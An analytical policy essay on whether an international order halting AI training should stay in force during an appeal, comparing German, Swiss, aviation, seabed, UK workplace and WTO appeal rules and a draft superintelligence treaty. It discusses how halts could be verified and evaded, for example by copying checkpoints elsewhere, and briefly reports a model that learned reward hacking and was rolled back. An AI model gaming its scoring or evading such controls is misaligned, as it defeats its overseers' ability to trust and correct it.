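# Whether an international halt on AI training should stay in force during an appeal

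## What it means for an appeal to suspend a training halt

A training halt is a binding order to stop training an AI model and not to start again without permission. Some proposals for the international control of AI would create a new body, the issuing authority, to monitor large training runs and order a halt if a developer's model reached a dangerous level of ability. The developer's home state might well appeal. Appeals take weeks or months, so someone has to decide whether training can resume in the meantime.

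No international body could order a halt to AI training in December 2026. In *The Law of Stop*, Perez (2026) surveyed forty AI laws, standards and company policies and found binding rules on stopping in only seven, all from single countries, the state of California or the EU. The EU's AI Act comes closest, since it lets the European Commission make a company restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, but this power covers only models on the market, not those still in training. Any account of how an appeal should work therefore has to draw on draft agreements, bills that no legislature has passed, and older fields of law under which regulators stop aircraft and drilling rigs.

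### What a halt stops

Training adjusts a model's parameters, the billions or trillions of numbers that determine how it behaves. Training frontier models takes computing on an industrial scale. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) uses "large-scale" to mean computing that occupies thousands of specialised chips for several months.

Developers save copies of a partly trained model, called checkpoints, during training. If training stops, it can resume from the latest checkpoint, losing only the work done since that save. Companies also use checkpoints for their own reasons. Perez reports that Anthropic rolled back the training of its Mythos Preview model in February 2026 after finding reward hacking, meaning the model had learned to game its scoring. Checkpoints make a temporary halt possible, but they are also a weak point, because anyone who copies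 a checkpoint's files to another data centre can continue training there.

In practice, a halt has three parts: the chips stop working on the training run, somebody keeps the latest checkpoint safe, and somebody else monitors the halt. The same chips can still run finished models for customers, which engineers call inference, but it is hard to prove to a suspicious outsider that they are doing only that. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) favours limiting the connections between chips. A group of 128 chips, for example, would keep its fast internal links but have only a very slow link to the outside. The slow link could carry text for users, but not the parameter updates that chips must exchange during a large training run.

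The operator could also keep a register of everything its chips did. Inspectors would re-run samples to check it, and the two sides would confirm that the unexplained chip-hours were too few for a forbidden run. Scher and Thiergart think this would be hard to do against a state determined to cheat, partly because re-running the samples needs a computing facility that both sides trust. Baker and colleagues add power meters, interviews and whistleblower programmes, and expect it to remain possible to get around the technical methods until much more research is done. Watching one halted run at a known site should be easier than policing a worldwide limit, though a checkpoint could still have been copied.

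None of the instruments in Perez's survey fully specifies what the operator must preserve after a stop or when it may start again. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill introduced in the US House in July 2026, is the only American proposal with a duty to preserve a model's parameters. This gap matters for an appeal because the checkpoint is the best evidence of what the model could do on the day of the halt, and it is also what the developer wants back. If the checkpoint is lost, a successful appeal does very little for the developer.

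### The three possible rules

In law, an appeal has suspensive effect if it stops the contested order from binding until the appeal is over. An agreement on AI could handle this in three ways.

Under **automatic suspension**, filing the appeal is enough. The halt lapses for the time being, and training may resume while the judges deliberate.

Under **no suspension**, the halt stays in force unless the appeal succeeds. The appellant, the state or developer contesting the halt, must comply with it while the appeal is pending.

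Under a **case-by-case** rule, the halt applies at the start, but the appellant can ask a judge for interim relief, which is any temporary order a court makes before it decides the case. Interim relief that lifts the halt until judgment is called a suspension order. Judges would grant one in only some cases.

When an order takes effect and what an appeal does to it are separate questions, though easily confused. Regulators in almost every field can issue stop orders that take effect without a judge's approval and are reviewed only later, as Perez points out. When the US Federal Aviation Administration grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019, its order was "effective immediately". An order like that can still lose its force a day later if the law automatically suspends orders under appeal.

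An invented case with assumed figures shows how much the rules differ. A developer plans a 100-day training run. On day 40 the issuing authority finds that the model has crossed a capability threshold and orders a halt. The developer's state appeals the same day, and the tribunal rules 90 days later, on day 130. Each idle day costs the developer a round $20 million, though the true figure would depend on what else the chips could be doing.

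| Rule | Idle days before the ruling | Cost before the ruling | The run on day 130 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic suspension | 0 | $0 | Complete since day 100 |
| No suspension | 90 | $1.8 billion | 60 days of training left |
| Case by case, suspension order after 10 days | 10 | $200 million | Complete since day 110 |
| Case by case, judge refuses | 90 | $1.8 billion | 60 days of training left |

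If an appeal automatically suspends the halt, the training run ends 30 days before the ruling. If the appellant then loses, the tribunal has upheld the halt too late to stop the run. This is a wrongful release, meaning that training continued during an appeal that failed. The authority could still try to have the finished model locked up or deleted, but outsiders cannot easily confirm a deletion. Perez notes that US regulators who have ordered companies to delete models rely on the companies' own sworn statements. If the halt instead stays in force during the appeal, an appellant that wins on day 130 has suffered a wrongful halt and lost $1.8 billion, and it cannot finish the run before day 190.

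This depends mostly on how much training was left when the authority ordered the halt (60 days) and how long the appeal took (90 days). When an appeal automatically suspends the halt, the ruling can affect the training only if it comes before the training ends, so the tribunal in the example would have to decide in under 60 days. Had the authority acted on day 5, the same 90-day appeal would have ended on day 95, with the model still unfinished.

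The same arithmetic applies to the case-by-case rule. Any suspension order that comes within 30 days of the halt lets the run finish by the day of the appeal ruling. On these numbers, the decision on interim relief settles whether the developer gets its model, though the judge may think of it as a holding measure.

### Suspending the finding or suspending the halt

The authority's decision in the example has two parts. The trigger finding is the official conclusion that the model has reached the threshold. The halt is the authority's response to that finding. A state can contest either one, and a court can suspend one without suspending the other.

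The finding that a model has crossed a risk threshold and the order to halt its development can be separated in practice, as an episode at OpenAI in August 2026 shows. The company reported that it could not rule out that Astra, a model then in development, had reached the "Critical" level for cyber capability in its own safety policy. Under that policy, OpenAI must "halt further development" at the Critical level until it has specified adequate safeguards. According to Perez, OpenAI instead moved the model into isolated test environments and paused internal uses that did not meet tighter security rules. Development continued. This was not a clear breach of the policy, because OpenAI had not made a firm finding. Still, a state could make the same argument before a tribunal, saying that the model is perhaps over the line but that isolation is enough and a full stop is excessive. Another state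 might challenge the finding itself by arguing that the tests were badly run.

If the court suspends only the halt, training resumes while the finding remains in effect, along with any other measures that depend on it, such as closer monitoring or stricter security. If the court suspends the finding, the halt loses its basis and is presumably suspended too. If the authority used that one finding to halt a whole class of similar runs, suspending it at one state's request might also let developers in countries that never appealed resume training.

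There is also the opposite risk, that an authority gets around a suspension by issuing a new halt. After the Deepwater Horizon oil-well blowout in 2010, the US Department of the Interior imposed a six-month moratorium on deepwater drilling. A district court blocked it, and the department replaced it with a new moratorium that had the same effect. Perez recounts that the district judge held the department in contempt, but an appeals court overturned that ruling because the injunction covered only the first moratorium and did not bar the department from imposing another. An AI authority whose finding still stood could likewise respond to a suspension order with a new halt the next day, and the appellant would have to start again. To make suspension effective, the drafters of an agreement need to specify which act the appeal suspends and whether the authority may reissue it.

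### What the leading draft agreement provides

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is the obvious place to look for an answer, as it contains a full treaty text with commentary. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which argues for stopping the development of superintelligent AI. *The Closing Window* (2026) and Finke's *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) both take the treaty's limits on training as their model.

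An Executive Council, initially made up of the United States and China, would govern the agreement. A Coalition Technical Body, headed by a Director-General, would do the daily work under the council. The draft sorts training runs by the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) they use. States would ban runs above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, apart from special exemptions. Runs between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP would need written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors, and the technical body could monitor them and demand checkpoints. If monitoring showed "worrisome AI capabilities or behaviors", the body could pause the run, or a class of runs, "until it deems it safe" to proceed (Article IV.2(e)). If the body could not verify what a set of chips was doing, the owner would have to power them off, and inspectors would confirm that they stayed off.

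None of the draft's fifteen articles provides a right to appeal a pause or addresses whether challenging a pause would suspend it while the challenge is pending.

Two provisions resemble automatic suspension. The first lets each member of the Executive Council veto decisions of the technical body, and on a plain reading a pause is such a decision. The United States or China could therefore cancel a pause on one of its own companies immediately and without giving reasons. This goes further than automatic suspension, because no ruling ever follows. States outside the Council do not have this veto.

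States would have to make do with the dispute procedure in Article XI. A state with a concern notifies the other state, which must acknowledge the notice within 36 hours and provide clarification within five days. After that, the complaining state can ask the Executive Council to help adjudicate, with no deadline. These steps suit a dispute between two governments but fit poorly when the complaint is about the technical body, which is not a party to the agreement and has no duty under Article XI to answer within five days.

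The gap looks odder when compared with the rule for urgent changes. If delay would pose a security risk, the Director-General can change the compute thresholds worldwide immediately, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the Executive Council approves it (Article III.4(d)). A pause on a single run, by contrast, lasts as long as the technical body chooses. A thirty-day limit on pauses would serve some of the purpose of an appeal. In the invented case, it would free the chips on day 70 and cap the loss at $600 million, but the run would then finish on day 130, the day of the ruling.

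An earlier version, *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, did contain the word "appeal". It gave the agency thirty days to object to a planned run and let it extend that period without limit, but states could "appeal excessive delays" to the agency's director or its council. That clause covered permission to start a run. The power to pause a run already under way was worded almost as it is in the later text, and it came with no appeal. The November 2025 draft replaces the thirty-day period with written approval from inspectors and drops the clause on delays.

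A state could also leave the agreement, but this is no substitute for an appeal. Scher and colleagues require twelve months' notice, during which the departing state must give up its large chip clusters or disable them. Finke recommends four months' notice, which is still longer than the 90-day appeal in the example.

The missing appeal matters less at the scale the drafters have in mind. The run in the example would almost certainly exceed 10<sup>24</sup> operations and fall under their outright ban, so the example assumes a looser agreement that lets frontier training proceed until a model crosses a capability threshold. By Scher and colleagues' figures, a cluster equal to 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips would reach the 10<sup>24</sup> limit in a little over a day. A permitted run about as long as the one in the example would use roughly 100 such chips, worth some $3 million at 2025 prices.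 Mistakenly pausing a run that small would be a nuisance, but a mistaken pause that costs $20 million a day is the kind of loss that states go to court over.

The draft does not say whether an appeal suspends a pause. The phrase "until it deems it safe" suggests that it does not, because it ties the length of the pause only to the technical body's judgement, but this is an inference. Under Article II, unauthorised AI development in breach of the limits in Article IV counts as an attempt to build superintelligence. Article XII allows other states to respond to such attempts, as a last resort, with sabotage, seizure of chips or military strikes. Whether a pause order is one of the Article IV limits is open to argument, so a government that kept training while its complaint was pending would risk such a response if its rivals read the text differently.

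## The case for lifting the halt automatically, with exceptions for emergencies

The argument for suspending the halt automatically starts from the idea that a right of appeal does little good if the harm is complete before the judges reach the case. Suppose the appellant in the invented case is right that the authority botched its tests and the model never came near the threshold. If the halt binds throughout the appeal, the developer sits idle for 90 days that no ruling can give back, and nobody can correct the authority until the judges take up the case.

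Courts have made this point most strongly in deportation cases. In 1973 Germany's Federal Constitutional Court heard complaints from foreigners whom officials wanted to expel before their cases were over. It said that suspending an official decision while it is being challenged is a fundamental principle of litigation against the state, because the constitution guarantees effective protection by the courts and officials could defeat that guarantee by taking steps that no judge could undo. The European Court of Human Rights went further in *Gebremedhin v. France* (2007). An Eritrean asylum seeker at a Paris airport could ask a judge to block his removal, and French officials usually waited for the answer. The court held that this practice was not enough and that where removal may lead to torture, a legal challenge must suspend it automatically.

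The case for this protection is weaker for a halted training run than for a deportation, because the checkpoint survives. The developer loses time and money but keeps its model, though three months is a long delay when rivals are still training.

The argument is much stronger against an order to delete the checkpoint, because it could not be restored if the appeal succeeded. An agreement that allows deletion orders should suspend them automatically during an appeal, whether or not it does the same for halts. Keeping a sealed copy for a few months carries some risk of theft, but far less risk than further training.

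Lifting the halt automatically would also spare the developer the cost of slow proceedings. If the halt stays in force during the appeal, each extra week costs the developer $140 million and the authority nothing, even though the developer controls neither the tribunal's calendar nor the authority's. Automatic suspension gives the authority a reason to check its tests before acting, file its papers promptly and ask for an early hearing. But it also gives the appellant a reason to go slowly, so some incentive to delay would remain.

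The last argument is that governments would find it easier to ratify an agreement that suspends a contested halt until judges rule on the appeal. Before letting foreign inspectors stop its leading company's most valuable project, a government will want to know what happens if the inspectors are wrong or biased. Automatic suspension would also be a milder safeguard than the veto in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues.

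There is little evidence that states bargain this way. Almost every state has joined the Chicago Convention, the 1944 treaty on civil aviation, which suspends many decisions during an appeal. But nobody knows how many would have refused to join if the treaty had kept those decisions in force. The United States has stayed out of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea even though that treaty gives mining companies similar protection.

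### Suspension by default in Germany and Switzerland

Germany has the best-known version of the rule. Under section 80 of its code of administrative court procedure, the *Verwaltungsgerichtsordnung (VwGO)* (Bundesministerium der Justiz, 2026), a formal objection or a lawsuit against an official order suspends the order. The person affected does not have to ask for the suspension or show a good case.

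The second paragraph lists the exceptions. Demands for taxes and public charges stay in force, as do urgent orders from police officers. Parliament can remove suspension for whole fields by statute. In any other case, the agency that issued the order can declare it immediately enforceable on the ground that the public interest or another party's overriding interest requires it.

The agency normally has to explain in writing why this particular order cannot wait. In its 1973 ruling, the Constitutional Court required immediate enforcement to serve a special public interest beyond the one that justifies the order. Otherwise an agency could defend immediate enforcement by repeating its reasons for the order. Under the code, the agency does not have to give written reasons if it labels its order an emergency measure and delay would be dangerous, especially to life, health or property.

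The person affected can then ask the court to restore the suspension. In residence permit cases, according to the Berlin law firm Visaguard, the court looks at the prospects of the main case and at the applicant's interest in staying in the country. Judges can restore the suspension in full or in part, set a time limit, attach conditions or require security, and later change their decision. The presiding judge can act alone if the matter is urgent. The code sets no deadline for any of these steps.

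Under German rules, the authority in the invented case would order the halt on day 40 and declare it immediately enforceable in the same document. Its written reasons for immediate enforcement would be hard to separate from the trigger finding, because the model's dangerous ability would justify both the halt and enforcing it immediately. German courts have accepted this overlap in law meant to prevent danger, where the reason for an order is often also the reason it cannot wait. The requirement of a special interest, the main safeguard against routine use of the exception, would therefore give an AI developer little protection.

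In Germany, a lawsuit has already automatically suspended a shutdown order for a hazardous facility. After the Fukushima accident in March 2011, German states ordered the country's seven oldest nuclear reactors to shut down for three months. The utility RWE sued over one of them, Biblis A in Hesse. The state ministry had not declared its order immediately enforceable, so the lawsuit suspended it. RWE could lawfully have restarted the reactor but left it off. A court in Kassel ruled for RWE in February 2013, but by then a new law had permanently closed Biblis A.

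This somewhat strengthens the case for automatic suspension, since an operator may hold back even when the law lets it resume. But RWE faced a hostile public and a state government that could issue further orders. An AI developer whose own government is backing its appeal would face much less pressure.

German lawmakers have also removed automatic suspension where they found it too risky or inconvenient. Many orders under the infection-control law stay in force while they are challenged, and so do building permits challenged by neighbours. An order to stop training a dangerous model looks more like an infection-control order than like an order in an ordinary permit dispute, where the general rule makes most sense.

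In Switzerland, an appeal also suspends the ruling by default, under Article 55 of the *Federal Act of 20 December 1968 on Administrative Procedure*. The agency may revoke the suspension in its original ruling, unless the ruling is about paying money. After an appeal is filed, the appeal body, its president or the judge preparing the case has the same power, and can also restore a suspension that the agency revoked. The article contains no test for revocation, but a request to restore the suspension "must be decided immediately", and the state is liable for losses if the request is arbitrarily refused or delayed.

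The Swiss rule on fines and fees is worth copying. An agency cannot revoke their suspension during an appeal, because it can collect the money afterward with little harm to anyone. An AI authority would likewise have a poor case for collecting fines during an appeal, even if it had an excellent case for stopping the training run.

ACA-Europe, an association of supreme administrative courts, asked its members about interim protection for a 2022 seminar. According to its report, *Techniques for the protection of private subjects in contrast with public authorities* (2022), most answered that an appeal does not automatically suspend an official measure. Nine countries reported that it does: Austria, Bulgaria, Croatia, Finland, Germany, Latvia, Malta, Portugal and Sweden. The count is uncertain because Finland and Croatia were partly describing the suspension of court judgments rather than official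 measures. All nine attach conditions. In Austria, for example, the appeal must be timely and admissible, and the authority can exclude suspension if it needs to act urgently against an imminent danger.

The survey also describes two rules that make it harder for a government to get around a court's suspension by reissuing the order, as the US government did after the Deepwater Horizon blowout. In Romania, if a judge has suspended an order and the agency issues another with the same content, the new order is automatically suspended too. In the Netherlands, an appeal against an order generally extends to any amended version of it. An AI agreement could adopt either rule by adding one sentence.

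Romania does not allow suspension of acts that concern defence and national security or that deal with the consequences of natural disasters and epidemics. Governments would very probably want to put AI halts in the same category.

### Sorting orders by type

German and Swiss officials decide separately for each order whether it is urgent. In several other fields, lawmakers or treaty drafters made most of that decision in advance by setting different appeal rules for different kinds of order.

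The closest international example is Article 86 of the Chicago Convention, which covers appeals against decisions by the Council that governs the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency. The Council can rule on disputes between states, and the losing state can appeal to the International Court of Justice (ICJ) or to an arbitral tribunal. An appeal suspends the Council's decision until judgment, except that a decision on whether an international airline is complying with the convention stays in effect unless the Council chooses otherwise.

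The split makes sense for safety, because an airline that breaks the rules may be flying passengers every day, while most disputes between governments can wait. By the same reasoning, a halt on AI training would stay in force, since it also concerns a private operator engaged in a continuing and possibly dangerous activity. But an AI authority's order would also be a decision against a state, which might call it a dispute between governments. Under a clause like Article 86, that classification could determine whether the halt stays in force during the appeal.

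Under Article 86, the Council can suspend an airline decision during an appeal, but it cannot keep any other decision in force, even in an emergency. If an AI treaty copied this clause and grouped halts with those other decisions, the authority would have no power to keep a halt in force during an appeal.

The International Seabed Authority regulates mining of the deep ocean floor beyond national waters. Under Annex III, Article 18(3) of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, it may not enforce a fine on a contractor, or a suspension or termination of the contractor's rights, until the contractor has had a reasonable opportunity to exhaust its legal remedies. Emergency orders are exempt and bind immediately. The Authority's Council can issue them to suspend or adjust operations "to prevent serious harm to the marine environment".

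An order to stop mining therefore takes effect only after any appeal if the Authority is punishing a contractor for persistent violations, but immediately if it is trying to prevent serious environmental harm. An AI agreement could copy this distinction. A developer that had lied to inspectors might lose its right to start future runs only after an appeal, but it would have to stop a dangerous run immediately.

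British workplace safety law makes a similar distinction. Under the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974, an inspector who finds a breach can serve an improvement notice, which gives the employer time to fix it. An inspector who sees a risk of serious personal injury can serve a prohibition notice, which forbids the activity and can take effect immediately. Under section 24, an appeal to an employment tribunal suspends an improvement notice until the case ends, but a prohibition notice stays in force unless the tribunal suspends it at the employer's request.

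In *HM Inspector of Health and Safety v Chevron North Sea* (2018), the UK Supreme Court held that a tribunal hearing such an appeal can rely on evidence that the inspectors could not have known about. The inspectors had prohibited the use of corroded metalwork on the way to an offshore platform's helicopter deck because they thought it was unsafe. Chevron later had the metal tested, and the results showed that nobody was in danger of falling through. An AI tribunal with the same power could order new tests of the checkpoint and overturn a halt that looked reasonable on day 40, which is a further reason to require someone to preserve the checkpoint.

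American aviation law has the most detailed procedure. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can suspend or revoke the certificates that pilots, airlines and others need to operate. Under 49 U.S.C. 44709(e), an appeal to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a separate agency, stays the order, meaning it puts the order on hold. But the order takes effect immediately if the FAA tells the board that there is an emergency and that safety requires it.

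Since 2000 the certificate holder has been able to challenge that emergency declaration separately from the order. It has 48 hours to file, and the board has five days to rule. If the board finds no emergency, the stay returns. The board must decide the appeal of the order within 60 days. These rules did not apply to the grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX, which the FAA ordered under a different emergency power.

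### Russia's appeal over flight MH17

Article 86 is currently suspending a politically important decision on the downing of Malaysia Airlines flight MH17. A missile brought down the plane over eastern Ukraine on 17 July 2014, killing all 298 people on board. Australia and the Netherlands brought a case against Russia before the ICAO Council in March 2022, according to the American Society of International Law. In May 2025 the Council agreed that the claims were "well founded in fact and in law", as ICAO announced. It adopted its formal decision on 30 June, finding that Russia had breached the ban on using weapons against civil aircraft in flight.

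Pezzano (2026) notes in *Can an aggressor invoke Article 89 of the Chicago Convention* that the MH17 decision was the Council's first on the merits of any dispute. In *The Flight MH17 Case and the Scope of the Appellate Jurisdiction* (2025), Foysal contrasts it with the earlier cases that reached the ICJ from the Council, which concerned preliminary objections. So there is almost no practice to show how Article 86 works when the Council has found a state at fault.

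Russia appealed to the ICJ on 18 September 2025. It mainly argues that the convention does not limit what states do in armed conflict, and that the Council therefore had no jurisdiction. It also disputes the standard of proof, the handling of the evidence and the finding that Russia was responsible. The Australian government called the appeal "deplorable", as Nelson (2025) reported in *Canberra slams Russia’s ‘deplorable’ MH17 appeal*. Under Article 86, an appeal suspends a decision whether or not it has merit, because the appellant does not have to show a plausible case.

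Russia's main argument would probably reappear in a dispute over AI. A state could describe a halted run as a military project and claim that the agreement did not cover it. If the halt were automatically suspended, training would continue while the tribunal decided whether it had jurisdiction.

In November 2025 the ICJ set the timetable for written arguments, according to the Centre for International Law's *The International Courts & Tribunals Bulletin* (2025). Russia had until 29 June 2026 to file, and Australia and the Netherlands have until 29 January 2027. Russia had stressed how complex and novel the case was. Its opponents replied that an appeal is limited in scope and that the Council had already gathered extensive evidence. Hearings follow the written stage, and a Russian foreign ministry official said they always take a long time at this court, as the state news agency РИА Новости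 reported in *Россия будет добиваться отмены решения совета ИКАО по MH17* (2026).

In early December 2026 the case was therefore still in its written stage. The foreign ministry's spokeswoman, Maria Zakharova, said in November that the Council's decision was "frozen", according to the Russian state agency ПРАЙМ's *Россия в суде ООН намерена вскрыть предвзятость расследователей по MH17* (2026). She is not a neutral source, but the wording of Article 86 supports her on this point.

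Freezing this decision harms the victims' families, who wait longer for any reparation. The Dutch government has spent more than €220 million on the disaster and still faces an obstacle to recovering the money, as The Hague Insider reported in *Dutch government’s MH17 costs rise to €220 million* (2026). But the decision concerns responsibility for something that happened in 2014, so delaying it does not put another aircraft in danger.

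The same timetable would defeat a halt on a training run. The other side's written reply is due 498 days after Russia filed its appeal, while the developer in the invented case needs only 60 more days to finish its model. If an AI agreement combined a clause like Article 86 with proceedings at this speed, and halts were among the decisions that an appeal suspends, a halt would bind only states that chose not to appeal.

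The MH17 case modestly supports the argument about consent. Russia calls the Council's decision illegitimate and says it will not recognise it, yet it is using the appeal procedure in the same treaty. Russia might not have appealed if the decision had stayed in force. But it might equally have done so, and with more reason to hurry, since an appeal was the only legal way to overturn the decision.

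Governments have still cited the finding during its suspension. In September 2026 the Netherlands, Australia, Belgium, Malaysia and Ukraine declared that two international bodies had found Russia responsible, naming the ICAO Council first. Government.nl's *Statement by the Joint Investigation Team Member States* (2026) mentions the appeal but not the suspension. A suspended trigger finding would probably circulate in the same way. Other governments would know that inspectors thought a model dangerous, and could tighten their own security or press the developer to stop. This slightly reduces the consequences of automatic suspension, though a warning, unlike a binding halt, cannot stop a determined developer.

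### Who declares the emergency, and who checks

An authority that had just found a dangerous capability would almost certainly declare an emergency. If it did not, the appellant would ask why it had stopped the run at all. So if an agreement lifted halts automatically on appeal except in emergencies, nearly every halt would fall under the exception and stay in force. The default would then matter less than the procedure for declaring an emergency and checking the declaration.

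| Rule | Orders that wait for the appeal | Orders that can bind at once | Who decides that an order is urgent | Who can check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | Most | Any the agency declares enforceable, plus fields set by statute | The agency or parliament | A court; no deadline |
| Switzerland | Most | Any except orders to pay money | The agency, or the appeal body | The appeal body, "immediately" |
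| Chicago Convention | Other Council decisions | Decisions on an airline's compliance | The treaty's drafters | Nobody; the category decides |
| Seabed mining | Fines, suspensions, terminations | Emergency orders | The Authority's Council | A special chamber of judges, with limited powers |
| UK workplaces | Improvement notices | Prohibition notices | The inspector | A tribunal; no deadline |
| US aviation certificates | Most | Orders the FAA calls an emergency | The FAA | The NTSB, within five days |

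In four of the six systems, the body or official that wants the order also decides whether it is urgent. The Swiss rule differs slightly because the appeal body can also make an order enforceable, and in aviation the treaty's drafters settled the question in 1944. Letting the body that issues the order decide whether it is urgent makes sense when even a few minutes' delay could do harm, but it makes the later review the only safeguard.

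The American timetable fits the invented case fairly well. The authority orders the halt on day 40 and declares an emergency, and the state appeals the same day. The state has until day 42 to contest the declaration, and a judge rules by day 47. If the judge finds no emergency, training resumes after seven idle days, which cost $140 million, and would finish on day 107. The appeal ruling is due by day 100, so the tribunal could still stop the run, but only a week before it ends. If the judge upholds the emergency and the state wins its appeal on day 100, it has lost $1.2 billion instead of $1.8 billion.

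Those figures depend more on the 60-day limit for the appeal than on the five-day review. A quick review of the emergency is useful only if the appeal is also decided quickly. If the full appeal took 90 days, a run that resumed on day 47 would finish 23 days before the ruling.

Five days might be too short to check much. For more than a decade after 2000, the NTSB's rules required the judge to assume that the FAA's factual allegations were true and to decide only whether, on those facts, the order could wait. The serious dispute over an AI halt would usually be about the facts, namely whether the tests were sound and what the model could do. A judge who had to accept the test results would uphold almost every declaration, but reopening them would require technical experts, secure access to the checkpoint and probably more than five days.

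The judge can still make a useful inquiry in a week, because a finding of danger does not by itself establish an emergency. The judge can accept the trigger finding for the moment and ask whether letting the run continue until the ruling would create a danger that a later order could not undo. A run with 200 days left and an appeal ruling due in 60 might not be an emergency if the model was isolated and still far from its final abilities. A run five days from completion is more likely to be one. This inquiry requires facts about the training schedule, the security of the site and the tribunal's calendar, which are easier to establish than a model's abilities. A state could also argue that isolation makes a full stop unnecessary, and OpenAI's handling of Astra suggests that some would.

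It would also expose halts that are too broad. If the authority stopped a whole class of runs because one crossed the threshold, the case for an emergency might be strong for that run but weak for a small one that had started the day before. The judge could keep the run that crossed the threshold halted and suspend the order for the others, much as a German court can restore suspension in part.

Who reviews an emergency declaration matters as much as the deadline. Under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, the obvious reviewer would be the Executive Council, where the United States or China would often be judging an order against its own company. The seabed treaty provides independent judges, but they may not substitute their discretion for the Authority's, so a contractor would have to show something like an abuse of power. An AI tribunal with such limited powers would have to let a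 mistaken declaration stand unless it was absurd.

A time limit can supplement a weak check. Under the seabed exploration rules, the Secretary-General of the International Seabed Authority can take temporary measures against serious environmental harm before the Authority's Council meets, but only for up to 90 days. In the invented case, a 90-day emergency halt would expire on day 130, the day of the ruling. The limit would matter only if the tribunal ruled late, in which case the chips would be released before the ruling.

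The choice of default would still matter when the judge is late. If a halt is suspended unless someone confirms the emergency in time, a missed deadline lets training resume, but if the halt is binding until someone lifts it, a missed deadline leaves the chips idle. American, German and British law all put the burden of going to the judge on the person who has to stop. Under a serious version of automatic suspension, the issuing authority would instead have to get a judge's confirmation within days or lose its halt.

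## The case for keeping the halt in force until the appeal is decided

The main argument for keeping the halt in force during an appeal is that a paused training run can resume from its checkpoint, while nobody can untrain a finished model. EU law and most of the national systems in the ACA-Europe survey also keep orders in force during an appeal by default, though that default covers ordinary orders as well as those that address dangers.

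Scher and colleagues argue that governments must stop dangerous systems before they are trained. Once a model exists, governments would have to control its use as well as any further training, and controls on use are more invasive. A model that could do much of the work of AI research would be even harder to contain, because it might find more efficient training methods and so weaken any limit on computing power. If the appellant used such a model for a month before losing its appeal, the appellant's researchers would still know any training methods it had found, even after the model was deleted.

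A paused run loses some of its value. Scher and colleagues cite a trend in which the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a run that started after the 90-day appeal in the invented case would need about a quarter less computing to reach the same level. An appellant that won would get back a checkpoint that was worth less, but this loss would be much smaller than losing the model.

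The argument also depends on where the agreement sets its threshold. If the threshold marks the point at which a model becomes dangerous, the checkpoint from day 40 is already dangerous, and the halt only stops it from getting worse. Guarding the checkpoint would then matter at least as much as stopping the chips. If the threshold is an early warning set well below that level, the remaining 60 days of training could take the model past the danger point, and the case for stopping during the appeal is much stronger. Scher and colleagues favour cautious limits because nobody can reliably predict when a model will develop dangerous abilities.

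### Rivals that have also stopped

Suppose two developers in different countries start the same 100-day training run ten days apart, and the authority halts both when the first reaches day 40. If an appeal automatically suspends the halt, the first developer's state appeals and its training resumes. The second state then appeals too, because appealing takes little effort and the alternative is to let its rival finish first, so the halt no longer binds either developer. If the halt instead stays in force during appeals, both runs remain paused and the first developer keeps its ten-day lead.

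A few months matter in the competition between American and Chinese AI developers. Finke puts American models about seven months ahead of Chinese ones, and Scher and colleagues estimate that a pause by the United States alone might last around six months before a Chinese company caught up. If only one side trained during a 90-day appeal, the seven-month gap could change by nearly half. Governments that had stopped their own developers would be unlikely to accept that to protect another party's right to a hearing.

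Keeping a halt in force during an appeal is harder to defend when the halt covers a single run. If the authority stops only the first developer, and that developer wins its appeal on day 130, it finishes on day 190, while the second developer finished on day 110. The authority's mistake has turned a ten-day lead into an 80-day deficit. Leading developers will often be the first to cross a threshold, so their governments, which an agreement most needs, have the most to fear from this rule.

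The authority could avoid this by halting every comparable run at once, but that would multiply the cost of a mistaken halt. Ten idle runs at $20 million a day each would cost $18 billion over a 90-day appeal. A narrower order might cover only the runs that inspectors expect to reach the same threshold before the ruling. That would preserve most of the fairness between rivals without stopping small or early runs.

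### What the World Trade Organization does during a dispute

Negotiators looking for a model might turn to the World Trade Organization (WTO), which has ruled on hundreds of disputes between governments. Its procedure, set out in a treaty text called the Dispute Settlement Understanding, supports opposite conclusions about whether a halt should stay in force during an appeal, depending on which part of the procedure the halt resembles.

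Suppose country A bans steel from country B, and B complains. The ban stays in force while a panel of trade experts hears the case, because the WTO text gives the panel no power to suspend a national measure before judgment. If the panel finds that the ban breaks the rules, Article 19 requires it to recommend that A bring the ban into line with them. If A cannot comply immediately, Article 21 gives it a "reasonable period of time" to do so, with 15 months as the guideline maximum. If A still has not complied, Article 22 lets B seek compensation, which is voluntary, or permission to retaliate by withdrawing trade benefits of equal value. Under the treaty's timetable, a dispute with an appeal takes up to 12 months from the creation of the panel to the final ruling, so the ban could last 27 months before B could retaliate.

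B's steelmakers recover nothing for those months because WTO remedies aim to restore lawful conduct and include no awards for past injury (Vidigal, *Remedies and Compliance*, 2022). The trade-law article *A Call for Interim Relief at the WTO Level* addresses the lack of temporary protection. Welsh's *Frustration through futility* (2016) also considers provisional measures, in a study of why the poorest countries make so little use of the system.

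The other half of the procedure favours the appellant. A panel's report binds nobody until the WTO's members adopt it, sitting as the Dispute Settlement Body. Under Article 16.4, they do so within 60 days unless they all agree to reject it or one side appeals, in which case they cannot consider adopting it until the appeal is over. Under Article 17.14, the parties must accept the appeal ruling once the members adopt it, which they do unless they reject it by consensus within 30 days. A has no duty to act on the panel's finding until the members adopt the appeal ruling.

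If an AI agreement adopted WTO practice unchanged, the issuing authority would compare its halt to A's steel ban, since both are measures under challenge. The halt would then stay in force until the final ruling, and the appellant would get neither interim relief nor money for the lost months. The appellant would instead compare the trigger finding to the panel's report, since in both an international body finds against a state. The finding would then have no legal force until the appeal ended, and neither would the halt based on it.

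Copying both rules from the steel dispute would not work for an AI halt. In the steel dispute, A's government imposes the ban and an independent panel writes the report. In an AI dispute, the same authority finds that the trigger has been met and orders the halt, so the two rules would keep the halt in force while suspending the finding that justifies it.

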